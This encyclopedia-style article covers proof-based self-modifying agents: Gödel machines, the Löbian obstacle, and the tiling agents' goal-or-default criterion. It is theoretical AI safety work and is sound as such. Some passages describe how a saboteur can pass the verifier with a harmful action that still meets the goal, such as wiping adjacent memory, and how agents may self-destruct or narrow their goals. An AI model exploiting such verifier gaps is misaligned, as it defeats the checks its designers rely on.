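# Self-modifying agents that act only when they can prove the result is no worse than their default action

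## Agents that need a proof before they act

A proof-based agent is a theoretical model of a decision-making program that may perform an action only after it has checked a formal proof about what the action would lead to. The condition it must prove is its *criterion of action*. Without such a proof, it performs a *default action*, which its designers fixed in advance and which some papers call the null action. Researchers have studied such agents since the 2000s, mostly to understand programs that can rewrite their own code, where one bad edit may spoil every later decision. Most criteria refer to the default. They may require that an action do at least as well as the default would, or that its worst possible result be the same as the default's. The agent therefore has to prove something about its default as well as about the action, and some agents cannot do this, so they always take the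 default action.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, imagine an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a newer version. The system installs an update only if it comes with a proof that the new version will leave the file alone. If the proof is missing or contains a mistake, the system keeps its current version. A missing proof is poor evidence of danger, since most harmless updates would arrive without one, but the system cannot tell which unproved updates are harmless. It also cannot wait until it knows whether a proof exists, because no general method decides this for every statement. The designer therefore chooses a default behaviour whose worst case is tolerable.

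This machine accepts any update that meets a set standard, rather than looking for the best one. Herbert Simon, the American economist and psychologist, called this way of choosing *satisficing* in the 1950s. Someone who sells a house to the first buyer to offer more than a price she fixed beforehand is satisficing, while a maximizer would want the highest offer she could ever get. The difference grows once the agent needs proofs. To prove that an action is good enough, the agent needs facts only about that action and the standard, whereas proving that it is the best takes facts about every action open to the agent, including those whose consequences it has never worked out. The drawback of satisficing is that the agent will choose a mediocre action over an excellent one if it finds the proof for the mediocre one first.

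### Suggester and verifier

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) divides such an agent into a *suggester* and a *verifier*. The designers expect the suggester to be clever but do not fully trust it. Given an observation o, it returns either an error value or an action a with a formal proof that the expected utility of a (how good its possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities) is at least that of the default action for o. The proof must be in a fixed theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent performs a, and otherwise it performs the default action.

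The split works because a small program can check a proof mechanically, while finding one can take any amount of ingenuity. The suggester could be a heuristic search, or a learned system that nobody understands. The agent only has to define expected utilities in the language of set theory, not calculate them, so that the suggester can prove theorems about them. Fallenstein and Soares relate the two halves to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's goal of an artificial general intelligence that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". A default of doing nothing, which is at least unlikely to destroy the world, achieves the second part, and the suggester is meant to achieve the first.

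At each step, the agent takes either the default action or an action that T proves is at least as good. Anyone who believes that the theorems of T are true can therefore conclude that the agent does no worse than its default. This conclusion depends on two beliefs, which Fallenstein and Kumar distinguish in the case of the operating system. The first is that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs, which engineers can establish by examining a small program. The second is that the conclusions of valid proofs are true, which is a claim about everything that T proves.

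The verifier guarantees only that an accepted action is no worse than the default in expected utility, as defined by the function the designers wrote down. If they left something out of that function, even a flawless proof will not account for it. The verifier also does not ensure that the suggester finds anything, and an agent with a useless suggester performs its default for as long as it runs. Nor does the verifier choose among acceptable actions, so a badly built suggester could pass over every good option and submit one that barely meets the standard each time. The model also treats the suggester as an algorithm whose only effect is its output. A real program uses time and memory and may be connected to a network, and checking its proofs does not limit the effects it has in those ways.

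### Building a successor

In the model of Fallenstein and Soares, an action determines both what the agent does in the outside world, such as moving a robot's arm, and the agent's internal state afterwards. Self-modification therefore needs no special treatment, because rewriting its own code is an ordinary action, and so is leaving the code alone. Ramana Kumar, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, described the same idea to Creighton (2019) in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*. He said one can view a self-improving agent as two agents, a parent and the child it turns itself into, and that the parent's total effects on the world include whatever its descendants do. The literature uses *successor* both for a second agent that the first one builds and for the first agent after it has changed its program. In either case, a proof that the change is acceptable has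 to cover the successor's conduct.

The parent cannot get that proof by predicting each of the successor's moves, because if it could do that it would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces a technical paper by Fallenstein and Soares, calls this the *Vingean principle*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know which moves it would play, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they could conclude that its moves would be aimed at winning. In the formal models, the parent's proofs may cover all of the successor's actions at once, but never a particular action that the parent has foreseen. For example, the parent may prove that the successor's motors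 start only after a valid proof has passed the checker, but it may not simulate the successor to see what the motors will do.

Fallenstein and Soares hold that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, does not respect this principle, and they turn to formal proof because a proof can cover all cases at once. They do not expect real agents to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but they argue that proof seems to be the best formal model of abstract reasoning so far, and that results about it may carry over to something more realistic. Some computer scientists want the proofs for their own sake. Nada Amin of Harvard, for example, argues that progress in verification and in large language models makes it worth demanding a proof with every change a program makes to itself (Amin, *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*).

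### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

"T proves φ", written T ⊢ φ, means that there is a proof of the sentence φ from the axioms of T. Since one can code sentences and proofs as numbers, a theory that contains ordinary arithmetic can also express the claim that such a proof exists. We write the sentence that expresses this claim as □φ, or as □ₜφ when it matters which theory is meant.

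T ⊢ φ and □φ are easy to run together. The first is a remark about T, made from outside. The second is a sentence inside T, which T may prove, refute or leave open. There is a safe step from the first to the second: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ, because confirming that a given string of symbols is a proof takes only a finite calculation. The step back is another matter. The *soundness schema* for T is the collection of all sentences of the form

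□φ → φ

with one sentence for each φ. Together they state that whatever T proves is true. Mathematicians who work in ZFC generally believe every one of these sentences about ZFC.

ZFC itself proves very few of them. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to any theory T that contains ordinary arithmetic and has a mechanically checkable list of axioms:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

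So T can prove an instance of its own soundness only where the instance is idle, because T already proves φ outright. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows in two lines. Write ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1:

- The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to "there is no proof of ⊥ in T", that is, to the consistency of T.
- If T proved this sentence, Löb's theorem would give T ⊢ ⊥, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

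### Where trust in an identical successor fails

Take a parent that reasons in T and is considering a child of the same design, with the same T and the same criterion. Let OK(b) stand for "performing b has an acceptable result", by whatever standard the designers chose. (Kumar remarks that the technical problem is largely independent of what "safe" means, and the same holds for OK.) The parent would like to argue as follows:

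1. The child's code lets an action b through only if b is the child's default action or the child has checked a proof of OK(b). So for every b that the child performs, b is its default or □OK(b) holds.
2. The child's default action is acceptable. The parent proves this from what it knows about the world.
3. For every b, if □OK(b), then OK(b).
4. Whatever the child does is therefore acceptable, and so is building it.

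Step 1 respects the Vingean principle, since the parent only has to read the code. How hard step 2 is depends on the world. The parent gets stuck at step 3, because that step is part of the soundness schema for T, the theory in which the parent reasons. By Löb's theorem, T proves step 3 only if T proves OK(b) for every b, and then the criterion would rule nothing out. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, where acceptable means at least as good as the default, T would have to prove that the child's default policy is the worst of all possible policies.

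This is the *Löbian obstacle*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. The parent has found nothing wrong with the child, but it lacks a proof, so it performs its default action instead of building a copy of itself that its designers can see is fine. The designers relied on the same four steps when they decided to build the parent. They could take the third step because they believe that whatever T proves is true, but they cannot make that belief a theorem of T.

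The operating system can avoid the obstacle by keeping its replacement mechanism fixed. Fallenstein and Kumar observe that it could require two things of an update: a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and a plain textual check that the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, has not changed. People then have to establish once that the checker and its logic are sound, and no version has to prove this about the next. However, the system can't improve the mechanism itself. If an update may alter the mechanism and the system must still prove that the result is safe, it needs a soundness principle that it can use repeatedly, so it faces the same obstacle again.

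It would also help if the parent could see the child's proofs. Parent and child use the same theory, so once the parent has checked the child's proof of OK(b), it has a proof of OK(b) too. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), by the mathematician Nik Weaver, makes clear that an agent cannot accept another's conclusion without the proof, even if it knows for certain that the other reasons correctly in the same system. It needs every line of the proof, which might be astronomically long even when it is quick to show that one exists. A parent deciding whether to build a child has the further problem that the child has not found its proofs yet.

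Weaver thinks changing the criterion would easily solve these problems. The obvious change, letting an agent act on a proof of □OK(b) as well as on a proof of OK(b), only lets a parent approve a child that uses the old, stricter criterion. A child with the new criterion may act on a proof of □OK(b), which leaves the parent with □□OK(b), and the new criterion doesn't accept that. Accepting □□OK(b) too doesn't help, because a child with that criterion may leave the parent with □□□OK(b), and so on. A self-referential condition that covers every layer at once would make the agent approve anything. Suppose ψ(b) is defined to hold if OK(b) holds or if T proves ψ(b). Then □ψ(b) → ψ(b) is true by definition and T proves it, so by Löb's theorem T proves ψ(b) for every b.

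Adding the missing trust to the theory as axioms fails for the same reason. Logicians can construct a theory that extends ZFC and includes its own soundness schema among its axioms, but Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so any action can be given a proof that a verifier using the theory will accept. Fallenstein and Soares also describe an informal version of this failure, the procrastination paradox, in which each agent in an endless series leaves a task to the next and nobody does it. They see one benefit in the obstacle, which is that an agent reasoning in plain ZFC cannot justify such a delay to itself. A parent can consistently prove the soundness of a *weaker* theory than its own. But if every child must reason in a weaker theory than its parent, a line of successors that starts seven levels above ZFC can rewrite itself only seven times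 by this argument. Parametric polymorphism, in which each agent proves its successors safe for an unspecified finite number of steps, is one attempt to avoid this limit.

Little of this depends on set theory. The proof of Löb's theorem uses three properties of the box and the existence of self-referential sentences. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief have all three properties when □φ means "the agent knows φ" or "the agent believes φ". The logics of knowledge also assume that whatever the agent knows is true, which is the soundness schema again, so with self-referential sentences in the language, Löb's theorem makes everything provable. The usual logic of belief makes the weaker assumption that the agent never believes a contradiction (□⊥ → ⊥), but with self-referential sentences this is also enough for inconsistency.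 Without such sentences the standard logics are consistent, so the problem arises only when the agents in a model can reason about their own reasoning. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid the inconsistency.

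## The 2000s: The Gödel machine rewrites itself only if that provably beats carrying on

Ten years before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the Löbian obstacle, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that can rewrite all its own code, including the part that decides about rewrites, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He called it the *Gödel machine*, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed a formula that refers to itself. Without a proof, the machine carries on with its current program, a default that was not chosen for being harmless.

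*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the Gödel machine's program as two parts that run side by side. A problem solver deals with the outside world, and it can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. A proof searcher looks for a replacement program, which the paper calls *switchprog*, together with a proof that switching to it would be better than carrying on. In MIRI's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink, who worked on an implementation in Schmidhuber's group, calls these parts the Solver and the Searcher, and adds a Scheduler that divides the computer's time between them. The Searcher can read and change all three.

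The proof searcher acts as both the suggester and the verifier. It runs many small programs that write proofs line by line and can add lines only through a few fixed instructions. One instruction copies in an axiom, another applies a rule of inference to earlier lines, and a third turns a reading of the machine's own memory, which also holds its inputs from outside, into a theorem. No proof can therefore contain an invalid line. Each program gets a share of the search time that shrinks exponentially with its length. If programs were written with only two possible instructions, one that is 100 instructions long would get about one part in 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, of the time. Schmidhuber regards this searcher as a starting point. The machine may speed it up like any other part of its code, but it has to find the proof for the first speed-up with the slow searcher.

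### The target theorem

Before the machine switches to a new program, it must prove a sentence of this form, the *target theorem*:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

- t₁ is a moment in the near future. Checking and switching take time, so the theorem is about the moment at which the switch would happen.
- s(t₁) is the complete state of the machine at that moment, including the present program and switchprog. Env(t₁) is the state of the environment.
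- switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1, the machine hands control to switchprog, and if it is 0, the present program runs on.
- ⊕ means "with this change made". The states on the two sides are therefore the same except for one bit.
- u is the utility function. In the standard case, u(s, Env) is the expected sum of all rewards from the present moment to the end of the machine's life, given the states s and Env.

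When a proof ends in a target theorem, a fixed routine checks that t₁ has not yet passed, sets switchbit to 1, waits for t₁ and starts switchprog. The new program may then overwrite the proof searcher, the axioms and even the utility function. The machine could not switch to a bogus utility function that assigns huge rewards for nothing, a case Schmidhuber considers, because both sides of the inequality use the present utility function u, which gives those rewards no value.

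The right-hand side is the value of the default, which is to keep the present program and go on searching for proofs. The present program includes the proof searcher, so if switchbit stays at 0 and the searcher later proves that another program is worth switching to, the machine will switch then. The right-hand side therefore includes the reward the machine would earn after every such rewrite.

The Gödel machine must prove that rewriting itself is strictly better than carrying on. Schmidhuber also gives a relaxed version, with ≥ in place of >, in which the machine rewrites itself as soon as it proves that the change will not make things worse.

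### The claim of global optimality

Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* states that, for any formally specified utility function and consistent axioms, executing the switchprog that the machine has proved useful is worth more than waiting for the searcher to produce another. In another paper, *The New AI*, he writes that provably none of the alternatives "is worth waiting for". The theorem addresses the concern that the machine might accept the first small improvement it finds and miss a much larger one, since the target theorem mentions only one candidate program. The proof relies on the fact that the alternative to switching now is to go on searching, and the value of searching already covers every program the searcher might find later. If one of those programs were worth the wait, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not prove it.

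Schmidhuber answers a worry about later rewrites in the same way. The new program may rewrite itself again, and the formula has no term for that second change. But the left-hand side adds up rewards until the end of the machine's life, so it includes the effects of every later change. A rewrite that prepared the way for a destructive one would have a low value, and the machine could not prove it useful. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, calls this one of the main points of the design.

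Schmidhuber calls a rewrite "globally optimal" relative to the machine's resources and its initial search strategy. The target theorem compares the rewrite with what this particular machine would achieve by waiting. Suppose the searcher has found a program worth 10 and a program worth 20 also exists. If the searcher would find the better program soon enough for waiting to be worth 18, the target theorem for the first program is false. If the searcher is too weak to find it within the machine's lifetime, waiting may be worth only 5, and the machine may switch to the program worth 10.

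The theorem also depends on the axioms. They have to describe how the hardware changes from one step to the next, what resources each operation uses, which inputs count as reward, how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs, what the initial program is and what the utility function is. They must also include enough arithmetic and probability theory to reason about all this. The machine can contain a description of itself without circularity, since a program can contain instructions for printing itself. The environment is harder to describe. The axioms specify a set M of probability distributions, one of which is supposed to govern the world. M may contain all computable distributions or just one fully predictable course of events. A wide M is more likely to contain the true distribution, but a target theorem must then hold for every distribution that the axioms leave open, which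 makes it harder to prove. If M leaves out the true distribution, the machine's proof that a rewrite is excellent may not hold in the actual world.

The theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which is too weak for the proof because a consistent theory can prove false sentences. By Gödel's second theorem, if ZFC is consistent, it remains so when we add the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", and the enlarged theory then proves a falsehood. Consistency is enough if the comparison in a target theorem comes down to a finite calculation, because the axioms would also prove the correct result and so contradict a wrong one. But a finite calculation may not settle the comparison when the machine's lifetime has no known limit or the value of waiting depends on an uncertain world. The argument then needs the stronger assumption that every target theorem provable from the axioms is true, and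 Schmidhuber's conclusion does follow from it. The suggester-verifier agent relies on the same belief in the truth of theorems.

### An asteroid and a plan that saves 1,000 people

In their 2013 paper on the Löbian obstacle, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Gödel machine's rule *meliorizing*, to distinguish it from satisficing and maximizing. A meliorizing agent replaces its current plan whenever it has proved that an alternative is better. They object that "better than the current plan" can be a very low standard. Suppose an asteroid is about to kill all 7 billion people, and the current plan saves none of them. The agent would switch to a new program that it had proved would save 1,000 people, even if a little more searching would have found a way to deflect the asteroid. The harm is greatest if the new program stops searching or uses up something that a better one would need, such as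 the only rocket.

Research on human choice had already described a fault similar to greediness, called melioration. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein et al., 1993) considers a consumer for whom eating caviar now affects how much she enjoys food later. A meliorator ignores this effect, so if it is harmful she eats too much caviar. When Schmidhuber says his machine is not greedy, he is in effect denying that it is a meliorator, since both sides of his formula count all later effects.

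His papers therefore contain a reply to the asteroid example. The machine compares the new program with continuing to search, not with a plan that saves nobody. If the searcher would find a way to deflect the asteroid in time, continuing is worth 7 billion lives. The target theorem for the program that saves 1,000 is then false, so a machine that proves only true theorems will not accept that program. This reading of the formula is correct, and the example is an objection only to a simpler rule that treats the current plan as fixed.

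Yudkowsky and Herreshoff answer that the machine can't compare a new program with waiting unless it forecasts suggestions that nobody has made yet. To prove that the program beats waiting, it needs an upper limit on what it would achieve by waiting, which depends on what its searcher would find. Running the searcher to see would take as long as waiting. Predicting its finds more quickly conflicts with the Vingean principle that one cannot foresee the particular choices of a more capable reasoner. The axioms could include a probability distribution over future finds, but someone would have to supply it, and the machine's proofs would be only as good as that guess.

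This answer shows that the machine may be unable to accept a good program, though not that it would accept the bad one. Suppose the searcher finds a program that saves 6 billion people, and nothing better would turn up in time. The target theorem is then true, but the machine can prove it only by showing that more searching would not save 6 billion or more. If it cannot show this, it carries on with a plan that saves nobody, which is a worse failure than the one in the original example. Any default that keeps the agent running has this problem, because the agent has to put an upper bound on the value of everything it might still do.

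The machine can sometimes compare a rewrite with waiting without forecasting what its proof searcher will find. If a program saves all 7 billion people, the relaxed theorem with ≥ holds whatever the searcher might find, because nothing can save more. The strict version still requires a proof that waiting carries some risk of doing worse. In one of Schmidhuber's own examples, the machine starts with a general method that has a long set-up phase without any reward, in an environment where pressing a lever repeatedly earns the maximum. A short proof shows that it should stop the set-up and press the lever. A deadline can also make the comparison provable. If the asteroid is ten seconds away and the hardware axioms imply that any further proof takes a minute, waiting saves nobody, and the machine can prove that saving 1,000 is better.

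Schmidhuber's 2009 paper gives an everyday example with a deadline. It is 8.00 pm, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The machine has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can prove that it should make a small change to its plan now and leave the route and tomorrow's decisions for later. The example shows that a sensible small rewrite need not rule out better ones. However, the utility function covers the rest of the machine's life, so the machine must prove both that it will eat tonight and that the trip won't reduce its later utility by more than the meal adds. Schmidhuber doesn't say how it would do this.

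He also notes that the machine never has to calculate either side of the inequality, only to prove which is larger. It may be easy to prove, he suggests, that doubling the speed of a subroutine of the proof searcher is worth the time the change takes. This looks like the best case for his design, since the faster searcher would find the same proofs sooner and nobody has to predict what they are. But Fallenstein and Soares show that the Löbian obstacle arises in this case. They consider a Gödel machine that could replace its proof searcher with a slightly different one, but must first prove that the new version will do at least as well. The new version will make further rewrites because it has proved them useful, so the current machine is in the same position as the parent that cannot approve a child of its own design.

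This undermines Schmidhuber's answer about later rewrites. He is right that a true target theorem takes all later rewrites into account, but he does not show that the machine can prove such a theorem while its successor still acts on proofs. The problem remains when a rewrite improves the proof searcher, but not when it deletes the searcher, as the machine might do if it only had to press a lever for ever, because then there are no later proofs to trust.

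Schmidhuber is not worried by the limits of proof, because where no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". But an engineer who believes the machine's axioms could readily approve the faster searcher. Steunebrink, whose implementation was still in progress in 2013, listed Löb's theorem among the possible obstacles. Some later systems named after the Gödel machine test their rewrites empirically instead of requiring a proof.

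## 2013: Reach the goal or leave things as they were

A Gödel machine can get stuck because it has to prove an upper limit on what it would achieve by carrying on. The agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) never have to work out what their default is worth. Each agent has a goal G, a sentence about the world that either comes true or doesn't, and treats all outcomes in which G comes true as equally good. It may perform an action only if it has proved that the action leads either to G or to the outcome that doing nothing would have produced.

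In one of their examples, an agent can write two numbers into two registers, which are small slots of computer memory. If the numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12, the agent earns $20. It loses $1,000 if it writes a wrong pair, and it neither gains nor loses if it leaves the registers alone. The answer is 2 and 6, and G is the sentence that the agent earns the $20. An agent that solves the puzzle itself has little use for the second half of its rule, since it could insist on a proof of G. The problem arises when it considers building another agent to solve the puzzle.

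### An agent that must prove success

Under the simplest rule, an agent takes an action only after proving that the action achieves the goal G. In the interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Fallenstein uses such an agent as a toy model. One would expect the agent to approve a new version that has the same goals and also acts only on such proofs, "so whatever it does will lead to a 'good' outcome". The Löbian obstacle blocks this inference, but the inference has another gap that would remain without the obstacle.

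To see the gap, take a parent A₁ that reasons in a theory T₁ and a possible child A₀ that reasons in T₀. (The numbers count down to the last agent in the line.) Assume for now that T₁ is the stronger theory and proves the whole soundness schema of T₀, so that the Löbian obstacle does not arise. Let *build* stand for "A₁ builds A₀", and let do(b) stand for "A₀ performs b", where b can be any action open to A₀. T₁ then proves each of these lines:

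1. build → for every b, do(b) → □₀(do(b) → G). If A₁ builds the child, the child performs an action only when T₀ proves that the action achieves G. A₁ learns this by reading the child's code.
2. For every b, □₀(do(b) → G) → (do(b) → G). This is the soundness of T₀.
3. build → for every b, do(b) → G. This follows from the two lines before it.

To build the child under its own rule, A₁ needs a proof of something shorter:

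build → G

This does not follow. From the third line, A₁ can conclude that any action the child takes will achieve G, but the line is also true of a child that takes no action. If the child finds no proof, it leaves the registers alone and earns nothing. Fallenstein's phrase "whatever it does" likewise doesn't guarantee that the child will act.

A₁ could close the gap by proving that the child will act, which means showing that T₀ contains a suitable proof and that the child will find it in time. This is easy in the puzzle, since a child that tries every pair of whole numbers up to 8 will reach 2 and 6. But A₁ can solve a puzzle of that size without help. A parent usually builds a more powerful child for problems it can't solve itself, and then it often doesn't know whether the child will succeed either. Under the strict rule, it could build a child only when success was already certain.

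### Adding the default outcome

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repair the rule by adding the missing case to it. They write ∅ for the default outcome, the state of the world that results if the agent takes no proved action. In the puzzle, ∅ is the state in which the registers are untouched and no money changes hands. Under the new rule, the goal-or-default criterion, an agent performs an action b only if it has proved

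do(b) → (∅ ∨ G)

where ∨ means "or". The agent doesn't need to know which of the two will happen. It only has to rule out everything else, such as losing $1,000.

Now let both A₁ and A₀ follow this rule. T₁ proves the following:

1. build → for every b, do(b) → □₀(do(b) → (∅ ∨ G)). The child performs an action only when T₀ proves that the action leads to ∅ or G. A₁ again learns this from the code.
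2. For every b, □₀(do(b) → (∅ ∨ G)) → (do(b) → (∅ ∨ G)). T₀ is sound.
3. build → for every b, do(b) → (∅ ∨ G). Any action the child performs does lead to ∅ or G.
4. build → ((for every b, not do(b)) → ∅). If the child performs no action at all, the result is ∅.
5. build → (∅ ∨ G). The child either acts or doesn't. If it acts, the third line gives ∅ or G, and if it doesn't, the fourth gives ∅.

The last line is what A₁ must prove before it may build A₀. The derivation also satisfies the Vingean principle, because it refers to the child's actions only in the general form "for every b". A₁ never works out which action the child will choose, or whether it will choose one.

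Both agents need the new rule. Suppose A₁ adopted it but built a child that still had to prove G outright. A₁ could justify this, since a child that achieves G whenever it acts also achieves "∅ or G". But the child, like A₁ under the old rule, could build a child of its own only if it could prove that this child would succeed, so the line of agents would usually end there.

### The same rule in every generation

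An earlier agent A₂ can approve A₁ by the same five lines, with every number raised by one. "A₁ performs an action" now includes A₁ building A₀, so A₂ doesn't need a separate argument about grandchildren. The agents tile in the sense that each parent passes the criterion to its child unchanged.

The guarantee must not weaken over successive rewrites. Fallenstein points out in Muehlhauser's interview that an AI may rewrite itself billions of times, so even a very small risk at each step adds up. A billion rewrites, each with a one in 100 billion chance of corrupting the goals, would carry an overall risk of about 1%. Experiments cannot establish such a low risk for a system that will later act in conditions nobody can simulate. Fallenstein regards checked proofs as the only known way to become that confident. If the axioms are true, ten thousand proofs from them are no more likely to reach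 a false conclusion than one, and under the goal-or-default criterion the ten-thousandth agent still leads to ∅ or G.

Because we assumed that T₁ could prove the soundness of T₀, Löb's theorem implies that the child's theory has to be weaker than the parent's. Fallenstein illustrated this in 2012 with a game in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. A player starts with a score of 1 and sees the source code of a program. The player may take the winnings, self-destruct, or double the score and let that program make the next move, when it will see the code of another program. Fallenstein considers a series of programs AI(0), AI(1), AI(2) and so on. AI(n) doubles only if it finds a proof that the program moving next is safe, which means that it will neither self-destruct nor hand over to a program that might. Otherwise AI(n) takes the winnings, which is its default. AI(0) looks for proofs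 in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and AI(n+1) uses AI(n)'s theory plus the soundness of that theory.

Each program therefore accepts the one numbered just below it. A player who accepts AI(7) and then meets the other programs in descending order reaches a score of 256 after eight doublings. If AI(0) is then shown a copy of itself, it has no such argument for accepting, so it takes the winnings even though the copy is safe.

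A weaker theory also makes an agent worse at its ordinary work. In one game from logic, a player cuts heads off a tree-shaped hydra that grows new ones, and every way of cutting eventually kills it. Peano arithmetic proves this for any particular height of hydra but not for all heights at once. The theory one level up proves the general statement. If an action is safe only because the general statement is true, the parent may be able to take it, while the child, with its weaker theory, has to fall back on its default.

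Parametric polymorphism is meant to stop this descent. *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes a program that proves that safety proofs will exist later, instead of proving safety directly. According to the post, the method is likely to be brittle.

### What the agent proves about its default

Only the fourth line of the derivation concerns the default. It states that if the child does nothing, ∅ results. A₁ doesn't have to prove that ∅ is harmless, better than what some other agent would bring about, or even unlikely to be worse than G. The designers choose ∅ and stipulate that it is acceptable to them.

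In the general argument for trusting a successor, the parent had to show that the child's default action is acceptable, and how hard this was depended on the world. The goal-or-default criterion makes this step easy because it counts ∅ as acceptable by definition, so A₁ only has to know what happens when a certain machine sits idle. However, the proof is no more reassuring than the designers' choice of ∅. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's asteroid example, doing nothing means that 7 billion people die. An agent using this criterion there could easily prove the fourth line and accept a child that let the asteroid hit.

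The designers also have to decide how much detail ∅ should contain. An idle child still uses memory and electricity, so a world with an idle child is not exactly the world in which A₁ did nothing. If ∅ describes the second world in every detail, the fourth line is false, and A₁ can again build only children that are certain to succeed. If ∅ instead means that the registers are unchanged and no money is lost, then an action that erases the rest of the computer's memory also leads to ∅, and the criterion permits it. The designers need a description that allows an idle program but excludes everything they would object to. To write it, they have to decide what they would object to, which is much of the work of defining a safe outcome.

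### Three children for the puzzle

Suppose A₁ is considering three possible children for the registers. The good child tries pairs of numbers in order. It starts with 1 and 7, which have the right sum, but their product is 7, so it finds no proof and moves on. It can prove that 2 and 6 have a sum of 8 and a product of 12, and hence that writing them earns $20. It writes them, and G comes true.

The idle child has an equally sound proof checker but a poor search procedure. Perhaps it starts with pairs of numbers above a million and works upwards. It never finds a proof, so it writes nothing and earns nothing, and the result is ∅.

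The faulty child's proof checker mistakenly accepts any pair with the right sum. The child writes 4 and 4, whose product is 16, and loses $1,000.

A₁ can approve the good child and the idle child by the same proof. It reads the code that guards the registers, confirms that only a valid proof lets a pair through, and follows the five lines of the derivation. The proof doesn't depend on the search procedure, so A₁ may not know which of these two children it is building. For the faulty child, the derivation fails at its first line because that child acts without a valid proof. No other proof can succeed, since "build → (∅ ∨ G)" is false for this child and a sound theory doesn't prove false statements.

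With numbers this small, A₁ gains nothing from having a child. But the proof mentions no particular pair, so it would be just as short if the task were to find two factors of a number with several hundred digits. A₁ could then safely hand the task to a much faster machine without knowing the answer.

The criterion takes no account of probability. Suppose a fourth child guesses the pair and is right 99.9% of the time but proves nothing. It would earn about $18.98 on average, because it usually wins $20 and loses $1,000 once in a thousand tries. Any such guesser that is right more than about 98% of the time makes money on average. A₁ must reject them all, though it may accept the idle child, which earns nothing. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff later turn to utility thresholds, which let an agent weigh such odds.

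### Proposals from people the agent does not trust

The parent's proof doesn't depend on the search procedure, so the suggestions could come from anywhere. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider replacing the suggester with people the agent doesn't trust. Anyone may propose an action with a proof that it leads to ∅ or G, and the agent acts as the verifier.

Someone who mistakenly believes that the answer is 3 and 5 cannot supply a valid proof, so the agent ignores the proposal. A saboteur who wants the agent to lose $1,000 can't supply one either, because a sound theory contains no proofs of false sentences. He can keep quiet about 2 and 6, or persuade everyone else to do so, and the agent will then earn nothing. The proposers therefore decide whether the agent reaches G, but they cannot leave it worse off than ∅.

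The saboteur cannot get around this by hiding what he knows. A conclusion that follows from true axioms stays true whatever else is learned, so no fact he hides could show it to be false. Probabilities can change with new evidence, so a bet that looks good on the evidence supplied may look terrible once the rest is known.

This protection is limited because the agent treats every outcome in which G comes true as equally good, so a saboteur can look for the most harmful way of achieving G. He might propose a command that writes 2 and 6 into the registers and wipes the memory next to them. The proof would still be valid because the agent would earn its $20. To guarantee that a saboteur can do no worse than ∅, the designers must word G so that every outcome that satisfies it is at least as good as ∅.

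### An agent that never succeeds

An agent can obey the goal-or-default criterion without ever reaching G. For example, a computer that nobody has switched on obeys it. An early reader of the paper pointed out that the criterion even allows an agent to destroy itself, because the result is also ∅.

This would matter less if the parent preferred children that succeed, but its criterion treats ∅ and G as equally acceptable. A parent that accepts the first child it can prove acceptable may well end up with a useless one. An empty program has no actions, so its proof doesn't need the first three lines of the derivation and is shorter than the proof for a child that acts. A search that tries short proofs first would probably find the empty program early.

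A child can also be useless because it is fussier than its parent. Suppose the parent's goal is G, but the child acts only on a proof of

do(b) → (∅ ∨ (G ∧ B))

where ∧ means "and" and B is some requirement of the child's own. The parent has no ground for objecting. Whenever "G and B" is true, G is true, so an action that leads to ∅ or to "G and B" also leads to ∅ or G. The five lines go through as before. But the child has fewer actions to choose from, so it falls back on its default more often.

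In the puzzle, B might be the condition that both numbers are odd. The only pairs of odd positive numbers that sum to 8 are 1 and 7, whose product is 7, and 3 and 5, whose product is 15. Neither pair meets the child's criterion, so the child never changes the registers. The parent would have accepted 2 and 6, yet it could approve this child with a valid proof.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff speak of barnacles, an apt comparison because such requirements build up over time, as barnacles do on a ship's hull. A child with the requirement B can build a further agent only if it proves that the result will be ∅ or "G and B". It can add a requirement C, but it generally can't build an agent that has dropped B, since an agent that looks only for G may well achieve it without B. Each generation can therefore narrow the goal, and later generations usually can't widen it again. This doesn't make the agents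 dangerous, but G may become steadily less likely over many generations.

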